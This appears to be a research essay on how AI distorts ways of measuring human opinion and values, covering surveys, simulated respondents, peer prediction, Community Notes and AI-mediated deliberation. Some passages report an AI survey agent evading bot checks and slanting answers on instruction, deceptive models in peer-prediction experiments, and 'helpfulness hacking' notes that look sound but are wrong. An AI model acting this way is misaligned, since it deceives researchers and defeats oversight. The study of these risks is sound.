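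Developers could still judge how the AI reached its answer, for example whether it gathered the right facts, reasoned consistently and revised its answer when the evidence changed. Kazeev and Phan also suggest training AI to predict what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. This is close to Railton's idea of what a fully informed person would want, and it has the same difficulty, since explaining the consequences may change the person. For questions on which reasonable people differ, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation, Kazeev and Phan would have the AI present a range of views instead of one answer. This would limit its influence, but the AI or its developer would still choose which views count as reasonable.

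Kazeev and Phan believe that their limits would also keep an AI from endorsing practices such as domestic violence and caste segregation. The limits help to some extent. An AI can accurately tell parents that hitting children harms their development, and most parents want healthy children. But hitting children at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries treat consensual same-sex relations as a crime, so respect for the law doesn't settle such questions and may even lead an AI to the wrong answer. Accuracy rules out the claim that homosexuality is a disease, but it doesn't determine what a community should approve of.

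Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that accuracy can be checked against reality, but that values such as those about gender roles have no such benchmark and "must be aggregated". A developer who wants an AI to respect people's values on these matters therefore needs a better way to find out what those values are than counting clicks.

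## Surveys and text archives as measures of what people think

Researchers can also learn what people value from polls, interviews and written records, which are older tools than clicks. There is a fact about what people think, but nobody can observe it directly, so researchers have to estimate it, and AI can now interfere with most of the tools they use.

### Private opinion and its public appearance

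People sometimes misrepresent their preferences because they feel public pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for this in 1987. If enough people do it, a policy that most of them dislike can look popular, because each person knows only what the others say in public.

In Saudi Arabia, a woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, to take a job. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, fewer than 15 per cent of women were in the labour force in 2017. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married Saudi men privately supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many similar men agreed.

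Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random selection of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. The men's private answers were probably sincere, since they acted on them once they knew others agreed.

A private opinion on one question may not carry over to another. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

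A norm of deferring to AI could hide a similar gap. Suppose 35 per cent of people think it foolish to overrule an AI doctor, but people guess on average that 70 per cent think so. Many who disagree will then keep quiet. AI could widen the gap without changing anyone's own view, for instance by shifting the stance of the posts it edits. Pollsters could detect the gap by asking people what they think and what they guess others think.

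If people may lie even to a pollster, researchers can use a list experiment. Half the sample sees three harmless statements, and the other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to say whether they agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, the 0.4 difference means that about 40 per cent of people agree with it.

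### AI agents that pass as people

All these methods assume that a person is answering. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that fills in online surveys on its own. Westwood built the agent and gave it an invented age, education, income and home state. It remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent, took a plausible time to read each question, and made spelling mistakes that suited its supposed education.

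Survey companies try to catch bots and careless people with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. It also refused to quote the American Constitution word for word, which few people could do from memory.

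The agent could also follow political instructions. It normally named China as America's main military rival in 86 per cent of trials, but this fell to 12 per cent when Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China. He estimates that 10 to 52 such fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll that size is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

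In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than getting into one. On a well-run platform, an agent would also need a credible account history and would have to pass identity and device checks. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

Prolific also funded a search for AI agents in real survey data. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged Mechanical Turk responses were so poor that they probably came from older, simpler bots. In a trial, Prolific's detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of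 124 completed by people.

Westwood replies that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detector. Four of the five agents in the trial were ordinary products such as ChatGPT, so an agent designed to escape detection might do better. AI agents seem to be rare in surveys for now, but if they made up even 1 per cent of respondents and all gave the same answer, they could change the result of a close poll.

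### People who answer with a chatbot

Real people can also ask a chatbot for answers. Earlier estimates of how often they do so range from 0 to 35 per cent, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Many of these estimates rely on indirect signs. In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, which may indicate AI use.

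AI use in online surveys varies greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting while 250 people answered questions about privacy and drones. They found signs of AI use among fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific but more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell.

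Sehgal and colleagues observed AI use directly by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the workers' 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT on only 1 per cent of the submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over time. About 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, but the heaviest users, 5 per cent of the group, accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

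The true figure could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, or lower, because the study covered only people who used ChatGPT every week. More than half of the assisted submissions included AI content in answers about personal matters, such as attitudes or preferences. About half involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't cover.

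In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, 11 per cent said they had used AI to help with a study, and a list experiment put the figure at 14 per cent. Both are far below the 68 per cent in the ChatGPT histories, although 63 per cent of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. The workers with histories had made about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use it. But some of those surveyed may have forgotten using AI or not counted a little help, which a promise of anonymity can't correct.

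### Simulated respondents

Some companies have stopped surveying people and instead give a language model a description of a person and ask how that person would answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes a well-known earlier study that simulated about 1,000 people, partly from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

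Ahn and colleagues show how such a score can mislead. Suppose people rate jazz from 0 to 100 and the average is 60. A model that predicts 60 for everyone will be roughly right about most people without distinguishing between them. In four public datasets, language models explained only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers around the average. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using the models. When people in one dataset answered the same questions twice, about 61 per cent of this variation persisted, so what the models missed was mostly stable differences between people rather than noise.

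The models also exaggerate differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with people's answers to the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Americans' political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their real confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulations. Larger models were no better. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles that was probably not in the models' training data. The models reproduced broad patterns reasonably well but not the spread of people's answers.

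*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), found that simulated surveys estimate American opinion poorly and are especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys also make some answers look nearly universal. A researcher who relied on them might conclude that AI had produced a consensus when people still disagreed.

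Election results provide a check on simulated polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Gallup is testing simulations against its own panel and found early results for the general population close enough to human answers to justify more work.

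Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that a poll collects new data about what people think, whereas even an accurate simulation produces none. If advice from AI changed people's views last month, a model trained on older text would not show the change. Simulations could also become more accurate because people have adopted the AI's views, as in Prewitt's example of the rising test score.

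### Changes in written and spoken language

Historians and social scientists also learn about opinion from letters, newspapers and online posts. These sources work best when people write in their own way. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) studied how AI affects more than 880,000 texts.

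The researchers first measured how much texts varied in writing complexity. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, this variation declined among Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. AI may not be the only cause. The decline among abstracts had begun before ChatGPT, and for news articles they found no significant link between the estimated amount of AI writing and later changes in variation.

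An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives clearer evidence of cause. They had three language models polish 2,000 Reddit stories and paper abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed almost the same, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent across models and datasets. There were exceptions, such as a rise in the measured variance when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

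Polishing also weakened clues to writers' traits. The researchers trained software to guess these traits from the original texts, then tested it on the polished versions. The table gives the software's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Political affiliation | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
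| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The software too often mistook writers for Democrats, men or older people. Someone who used it to study political debate online might therefore think that Republicans had left the discussion when they had only started using AI to edit their posts. New software trained on AI-edited texts might recover some of the lost clues about who wrote them. Style should also not be confused with opinion, since two people can defend opposite views in the same smooth prose.

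AI vocabulary has entered speech as well. According to *Role Reversals* in Communications of the ACM, researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Germany analyzed 740,000 hours of recorded talk and found that people had begun to use more of the words that AI overuses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists "delve" and "meticulous" among these words. The researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing actual usage with an estimate of usage without ChatGPT.

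Some of the speakers may have been reading aloud text that AI had helped write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is a useful comparison because it covers only unscripted speech. It found a moderate rise in most AI-associated words but no significant rise for "delve", and it could not establish that AI was the cause. To establish the cause, researchers would need to follow speakers for years and record how much AI language each encountered. Even that would show only a change in vocabulary, which is a much smaller change than adopting a new value.

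### Better samples and identity checks

Pollsters can keep out most fake respondents by choosing whom to ask. The Pew Research Center mails letters to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), this also makes cheating unprofitable. Someone with five fake accounts could earn $30,000 a month from polls that anyone can join, whereas a member of Pew's panel could earn about $22 from its surveys. The main drawback of address-based samples is their cost, but Westwood agrees that they are probably immune to his agent.

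People recruited by letter can still ask a chatbot for answers if they complete the survey online. An interviewer who visits them can prevent this, but people may be less willing to admit an unpopular view in person, a problem known as preference falsification. Interviewers can limit that risk by handing over a tablet for the sensitive questions or by using a list experiment. Scoring rules that reward honest answers may also help.

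Identity checks are cheaper, but they can establish only that an account belongs to a real person, not that the person thought of the answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's behaviour across many studies, since a few people account for most AI use. In their data, removing the 5 per cent of workers who used AI most would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1 to 0.4 per cent. This would work only if platforms could identify those workers without seeing their ChatGPT histories.

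### Misreported opinion and changed opinion

A survey can misreport what people think, or it can accurately report opinions that AI has changed. Better methods can fix only the first problem. For example, if AI wrote a fifth of the answers to an online poll on whether it is foolish to overrule an AI's advice, and always favoured deferring, the poll would overstate how many people hold that view.

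| What the figure describes | Share who think it foolish |
|---|---|
| Opinion if AI had never existed | 30% |
| Actual opinion today | 50% |
| Result of the online poll | 60% |

A careful survey of real people would lower the result from 60 to 50 per cent. Even a perfect survey would not lower it further, because half the population really holds this view. To find out that AI had raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent, researchers would need a no-AI baseline, and they would still have to judge whether the change was for the better.

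It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. If a woman asks a chatbot what to answer while she fills in a survey, her answer is contaminated. If she discussed the question with the chatbot last week and now agrees with it, the survey should record her new opinion. But if she has no settled view and would consult the chatbot before any real decision, an answer written with its help may predict her decision more accurately than one she gives alone, though it is worse evidence of what she thinks herself. Researchers could ask her the question with and without the chatbot and report the difference.

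### Archives from before AI writing spread

Dated archives preserve opinions that people recorded before today's AI systems could influence them. The General Social Survey, for example, has collected Americans' answers since 1972. Sourati and colleagues used texts from before ChatGPT to be sure that people had written them. More recent archives are less reliable as records of human writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

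An old archive can still misrepresent the opinions of its time. Newspapers overrepresent people who write for a living, and people in the past hid unpopular views too. Archives also lack answers to questions that nobody asked. Few pollsters in 2010 asked whether a child should confide in a chatbot, and anyone who answered would have imagined something very different from the chatbots of 2026.

A comparison with the past also can't isolate the effect of AI, since some of the change might have happened anyway. An archive would at least prevent people from believing they had always thought as they do now, and it would preserve the reasons people gave at the time for anyone who wanted to reconsider them.

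To keep such a record for later generations, researchers would need to survey a random sample of people about AI now and store several copies of the results where nobody can quietly edit them. They should keep the original answers, not just summaries, because readers in 2050 will probably ask an AI what the archive contains, and some will need to check its account against what people actually wrote.

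## Methods that judge by agreement when no outcome is available

An old survey can show that opinion has changed, but not which opinion was right. When no outcome can settle that, researchers sometimes judge an answer by how it relates to other people's answers. Universities do something similar when students grade each other's essays, as does X when volunteers decide which fact-checks to show. These methods work best when people reach their answers separately. If they all asked the same AI, they may agree only because it gave them all the same answer.

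### Peer prediction and the truth serum

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which rewards people for honest reports that nobody can check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains the idea using academic peer review. A good paper should impress most reviewers, so one reviewer's honest opinion helps predict what another will think. The organiser uses each reviewer's report to forecast what a second, randomly chosen reviewer will say, and pays the first reviewer more if the forecast is more accurate.

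Suppose good and bad papers are equally common, and a reviewer who likes a paper has a 68 per cent chance of being matched with another who likes it. If she reports that the paper is good, the organiser forecasts a 68 per cent chance that the other reviewer likes it, which is correct. If she lies, the organiser forecasts 32 per cent, and she earns less on average. She therefore does best by being honest, as long as the other reviewers are honest.

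*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for research in economic theory, describes two weaknesses. The payment can reward honesty only if a reviewer's own impression helps predict what the other reviewer will report. Reviewers can also earn at least as much by reporting nothing useful as by reporting honestly. In the example, if they all called every paper good, the forecast of 68 per cent would come true every time, and they would earn more than honest reviewers.

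Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works for opinions as well as facts. Each person gives an answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), people earn more if their answer is "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than the group predicted. They also earn more for accurate estimates. People tend to treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. This gives them a reason to report it honestly.

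An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. If 35 per cent of people think it foolish to overrule an AI doctor, but everyone predicts 70 per cent, that answer scores log(0.35/0.70), or −0.69. The opposite answer scores log(0.65/0.30), or 0.77. The rule would reward people for revealing a majority view they had been hiding, but they could not foresee this because they all misjudge one another's views. Prelec's proof that the rule rewards honesty assumes a very large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.

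Even if the truth serum worked perfectly, it would measure only what people currently believe. Someone whose view an AI changed last year can report the new view honestly and earn the full reward.

### When copying pays better than judging

Later versions of peer prediction ask each rater many questions. They measure how often two raters agree on the same question, then subtract how often their answers match on unrelated questions. Raters who always say "good" gain nothing, because their answers match just as often on unrelated questions. But many versions still assume people's information is independent. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a paper under review, where each reader's impression is drawn separately once the paper's true quality is fixed.

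An example shows what happens when an AI breaks this assumption. Suppose each question has two equally likely answers, and two raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently. They agree 68 per cent of the time, because both are right 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both instead copy one AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, they always agree. In either case, one rater's answer to a question matches the other's answer to an unrelated question half the time.

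| What the two raters do | Accuracy | Agreement on the same question | Score after subtracting 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge for themselves | 80% each | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| One judges and the other copies the AI | 80% and 60% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Both copy the AI | 60% each | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The rule gives the copiers almost three times the score of the honest raters, although the copiers are less accurate. It discourages the first few copiers, since a lone copier scores only 0.06. But once more than about 21 per cent of the other raters copy the AI, copying, which also takes less effort, scores higher than judging.

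An organiser can reduce the problem by checking some answers against reports from people it trusts. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) describes a scheme for grading coursework in which trusted graders check one layer of students, and peer prediction rewards the students in the layers below. As its subtitle suggests, the paper casts doubt on such combinations. Trusted reports are at least possible for factual questions, but to check answers about whether people should defer more to AI, the organiser would first have to decide whose judgment to trust.

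### Peer prediction among language models

Language models can replace the human raters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train models without showing them any correct answers. Several models answer a question, and an answer scores well if it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict another model's answer. The score for answer A is log P(B | A) − log P(B), where B is the other model's answer and P is the expert's probability. For example, if reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 0.1 to 0.2, A scores log 2, or 0.69. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict the other models' answers, including their mistakes.

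To test this as a training method, the researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This second step recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly.

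Peer prediction detected deception better as the size gap between the expert and the other models grew. It worked even when the gap was more than a hundredfold, whereas direct grading did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and his co-authors compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone has to rely on the informant, who can then help a lot by being honest or do a lot of damage by lying.

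The method's success depended on the subject. The researchers had kept the correct answers aside, so they could compare scores with accuracy.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In the humanities, the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy, and in general knowledge, more accurate models tended to score lower. These failures could be detected because the questions had right answers. If someone used the method to judge the merit of a norm, they would have no accuracy figures to reveal such a failure.

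The method depends on the other models' answers being independent. In one test with four copies of the same model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher. Qiu and colleagues report that the method also detected deception among models from different families, so it does more than reward similar answers. They also prove that honesty is close to the best strategy in a large and varied enough pool, even if its members start with different beliefs. But they acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. Models could also make the same mistake without colluding, since many of them learn from similar text.

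### How Community Notes rewards agreement across camps

People who share a political outlook may also share mistakes, so agreement between opponents can be better evidence than agreement in general. X's Community Notes uses this idea. Volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if it gets good ratings from people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the original algorithm. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since adopted or tested similar systems.

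The core of the algorithm is an equation that predicts how a rater u will rate a note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) defines μ as the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful and i_u as how generous the individual rater is. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X displays a note only if its score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is not too one-sided. About 9 per cent of notes are displayed.

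The table gives a simplified example. Ratings run from 0 to 1, μ + i_u is 0.30 for every rater, and f_u is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for those on the right.

| Note | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Viewpoint f_n | Helpfulness i_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular only on the right | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No |
| Fairly popular on both sides | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
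| The same note, after an influence on the right only | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.375 | No |
| The same note, after an equal influence on both sides | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

If four fifths of the raters were on the right, the first note would have an average rating of 0.74 and easily win a simple vote. The equation attributes much of this support to viewpoint. But when an influence raises both sides' ratings equally, the equation counts the whole increase as helpfulness, whether the note improved or an AI taught people on both sides to like that kind of note.

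An influence that made people more generous towards all notes would mainly raise μ and wouldn't help any particular note. Influence becomes a problem when it favours some notes over others, such as those that tell people to trust an AI's diagnosis. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X gives each rater a single viewpoint number "to avoid overfitting". If the left and the right each include people who defer to AI and people who don't, this number may not reflect that division at all. Agreement between left and right would then be weak evidence that people who distrust AI find the note convincing.

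### Accuracy and missing notes

Where researchers can check the facts, notes that X displays have often been accurate. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged about 98 per cent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But the AI-based checks in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) disagreed with human ratings of "helpful" on relevance for 11.7 per cent of health notes and on correctness for 14.0 per cent. Some notes cited evidence that had little to do with their claims. The checks can be wrong too, but they suggest that people can agree a note is helpful without checking its sources.

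Bridging also leaves many accurate notes unseen. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that the vast majority of notes never appear, partly because opposing raters often can't agree on divisive topics. Some notes have too few ratings. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 10 ratings needs an average rating 0.76 above what the raters' generosity and viewpoints predict, compared with 0.44 for a note with 100 ratings.

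X also does not display notes that confirm a true post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 per cent true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the study, but readers could not see them under the posts. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and their accuracy is hard to judge. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3 per cent.

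### Raters who learn to agree

Raters can lose their independence even when AI is not involved. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring raters by whether they agreed with the final decision on a note, and new contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters in the minority camp then moved towards the majority. Their average distance from the political centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41 on the algorithm's scale. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

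Alimohammadi and colleagues think these figures reflect raters protecting their scores by anticipating the majority's decision, rather than the two camps beginning to understand each other. The scores gave raters an obvious reason to conform. However, the study compares periods and is not a randomised trial, so other changes, such as Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022, may also have contributed.

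Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their algorithm first accounts for the note, the rater's generosity and the rater's viewpoint, then measures how much the rater's remaining deviations vary. This method might also reward someone who copies an AI, since an AI can be very consistent.

Laprevotte suggests using past decisions as precedents. X would publish a note if its ratings were stronger than those of several notes it had already published, with support measured separately in each camp. In a test on 857,256 notes, the rule would have published about three quarters of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 that X did not. Raters judged these additions about as good as the notes that only X published. The old decisions would provide a fixed record of how much support was once enough,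 but the rule compares only ratings, so it would not detect if raters changed their minds about what deserves support.

### Notes by AI writers

AI now writes many of the notes, though humans still decide which ones appear. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer, which their team built at SpaceXAI, X's parent company. It wrote 52 per cent of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026. One of its models learned from past ratings what people find helpful. Others discard drafts that raters would probably reject, and another deletes notes that are doing badly.

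Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write notes that seem balanced and well researched but are wrong. Other approval signals have the same problem, except that here the AI has to please both camps. Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were very bad at noticing false claims, so both camps could easily miss the same error.

The best field evidence so far comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

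Raters were more likely to say that the AI's notes had good sources, and an outside rating service also judged the sources it could match to be more reliable. But despite their higher ratings, the AI's notes did not draw fewer complaints about errors from raters who had reservations about a note. Of these raters, 24.0 per cent tagged the AI's notes as incorrect, compared with 22.6 per cent for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Bakker did not have experts check whether the notes were true, which would have been the best test of belief accuracy.

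Defenders of AI-written notes reply that trust in the system depends on who rates the notes, not who writes them. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, want humans to remain the only raters. They also suggest having two AIs debate a note in front of a rater, one attacking it and the other defending it. The debate could expose a false source the rater would have missed, but it would give AI more influence over the rating.

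Human judgment may already be less separate from AI than the division of labour suggests. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6 per cent of human notes cited Grok. Miller and colleagues report that 42 per cent of posts with a Helpful note had no note proposed by a human. They infer that people saw no need for an alternative, but some may also have stopped trying. X could test whether raters still notice mistakes by having specialists check a random sample of displayed notes each month. This would work for claims about vaccine trials, but not for claims about how much people ought to trust AI.

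### AI as a mediator

Deliberation lets people explain their reasons and change their minds before anyone measures agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on political questions. An AI drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse, participants ranked and criticised them, and the AI wrote a revised version. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

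Later projects combined AI with bridging. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One of its methods ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least, so a statement with 70 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other ranks above one with 95 and 40 per cent. The project also used the mathematics of Community Notes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) warns that such methods usually offer no theoretical guarantees, for instance that the chosen statements will represent minorities fairly.

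The parts of these methods that are independent of AI are what participants write before they see a draft and how they vote afterwards. But AI can replace even the vote. In one procedure in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a language model is given a list of statements, without anyone's votes, and picks the one that seems most likely to satisfy people with different views. In another version, it is also given 20 people's rankings of the statements, which provide some evidence of what they want.

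When people do vote, the AI still chooses the wording. For example, if half a group wants AI tutors in schools and half doesn't, the AI might propose "AI tutors with parental consent". Everyone may accept this even though "human tutors for children who fall behind" would have been just as popular. Defenders can reply that human mediators also choose their words, and that participants are free to criticise a draft or rank it last. This is a fair answer if groups have different mediators, but if one AI mediated every debate in a country, its habits would look like common ground. To test how much the mediator matters, researchers could give the same opening opinions to several AIs and several people, and see whether groups with similar opinions agree on different statements.

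### Moral graphs

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a way to find out which values people consider wiser, whereas deliberation is usually used to find a statement that people accept now. Participants describe what matters to them in a particular situation, such as advising someone who faces a hard choice. An AI groups related values and writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants then say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, and together these arrows form a moral graph.

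A new value counts as wiser than an old one if it clarifies what was really important in the old value or balances that value with something else that matters. For example, a parent might move from "children should obey" to "children should learn to judge for themselves, with help". This standard resembles Charles Taylor's account of a gain in moral understanding. It also resembles Mill's appeal to competent judges, except that participants can judge the change from a story and don't need to have lived by both values.

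The AI writes the stories that people vote on, and its instructions are to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. This could undermine the votes, which are supposed to keep the graph independent of the AI. A good writer could probably make either a change or its reverse seem wise. To check, researchers could show 500 people a story about someone who learns to rely on AI advice, and another 500 a story about someone who learns to rely on it less. If 70 per cent of each group thought the person had become wiser, the stories would have influenced the votes more than the values did.

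According to the paper, stories help voters make an informed choice by showing them the moral reasoning behind a change in values. Voters do need some account of why a value might be better, since a bare list of values would be hard to judge. Stories by people who had actually made the change, in either direction, would still provide that account and would leave the AI less room to steer voters. But if most of those people had changed their values after talking to an AI, their stories would carry its influence too.

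### Historical texts as a test of moral change

*ProgressGym* (2024) tests whether AI can learn how moral views change, using nine centuries of text and 18 language models that represent different historical periods. The evidence comes from people who lived before chatbots existed. The motivation is a concern that AI trained on today's values will reinforce today's moral mistakes, as an AI from 1700 might have reinforced the acceptance of slavery.

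There are three kinds of task. In PG-Follow, an AI has to keep up with values as they change. In PG-Predict, it has to anticipate how they will change next. PG-Coevolve concerns the feedback loop in which AI and people change each other's values.

Like other dated archives, the historical texts are independent of today's AI, so developers can score a prediction about the nineteenth century against what people wrote then. But this tests whether the AI has correctly described opinion at the time. An AI that had learned to follow the values of slaveholding planters would have scored well in their time. Someone has to decide which changes were progress before the AI can learn to promote progress.

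Defenders can reply that this is better than fixing an AI's values as they are now, since people have often been wrong about morality. They can also say that people today agree that some past changes, such as the abolition of slavery, were good, and that an AI might learn from these how good changes come about. That could help as long as future changes resemble past ones. The record also becomes less independent of AI once it includes texts that AI helped to write, and an AI that advises people could make its own predictions about their values come true.

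PG-Coevolve addresses this problem directly, but old texts can't show how people respond to AI advice, because their writers never received any. So researchers must simulate those responses, and language models have so far been poor substitutes for people in surveys about the present.
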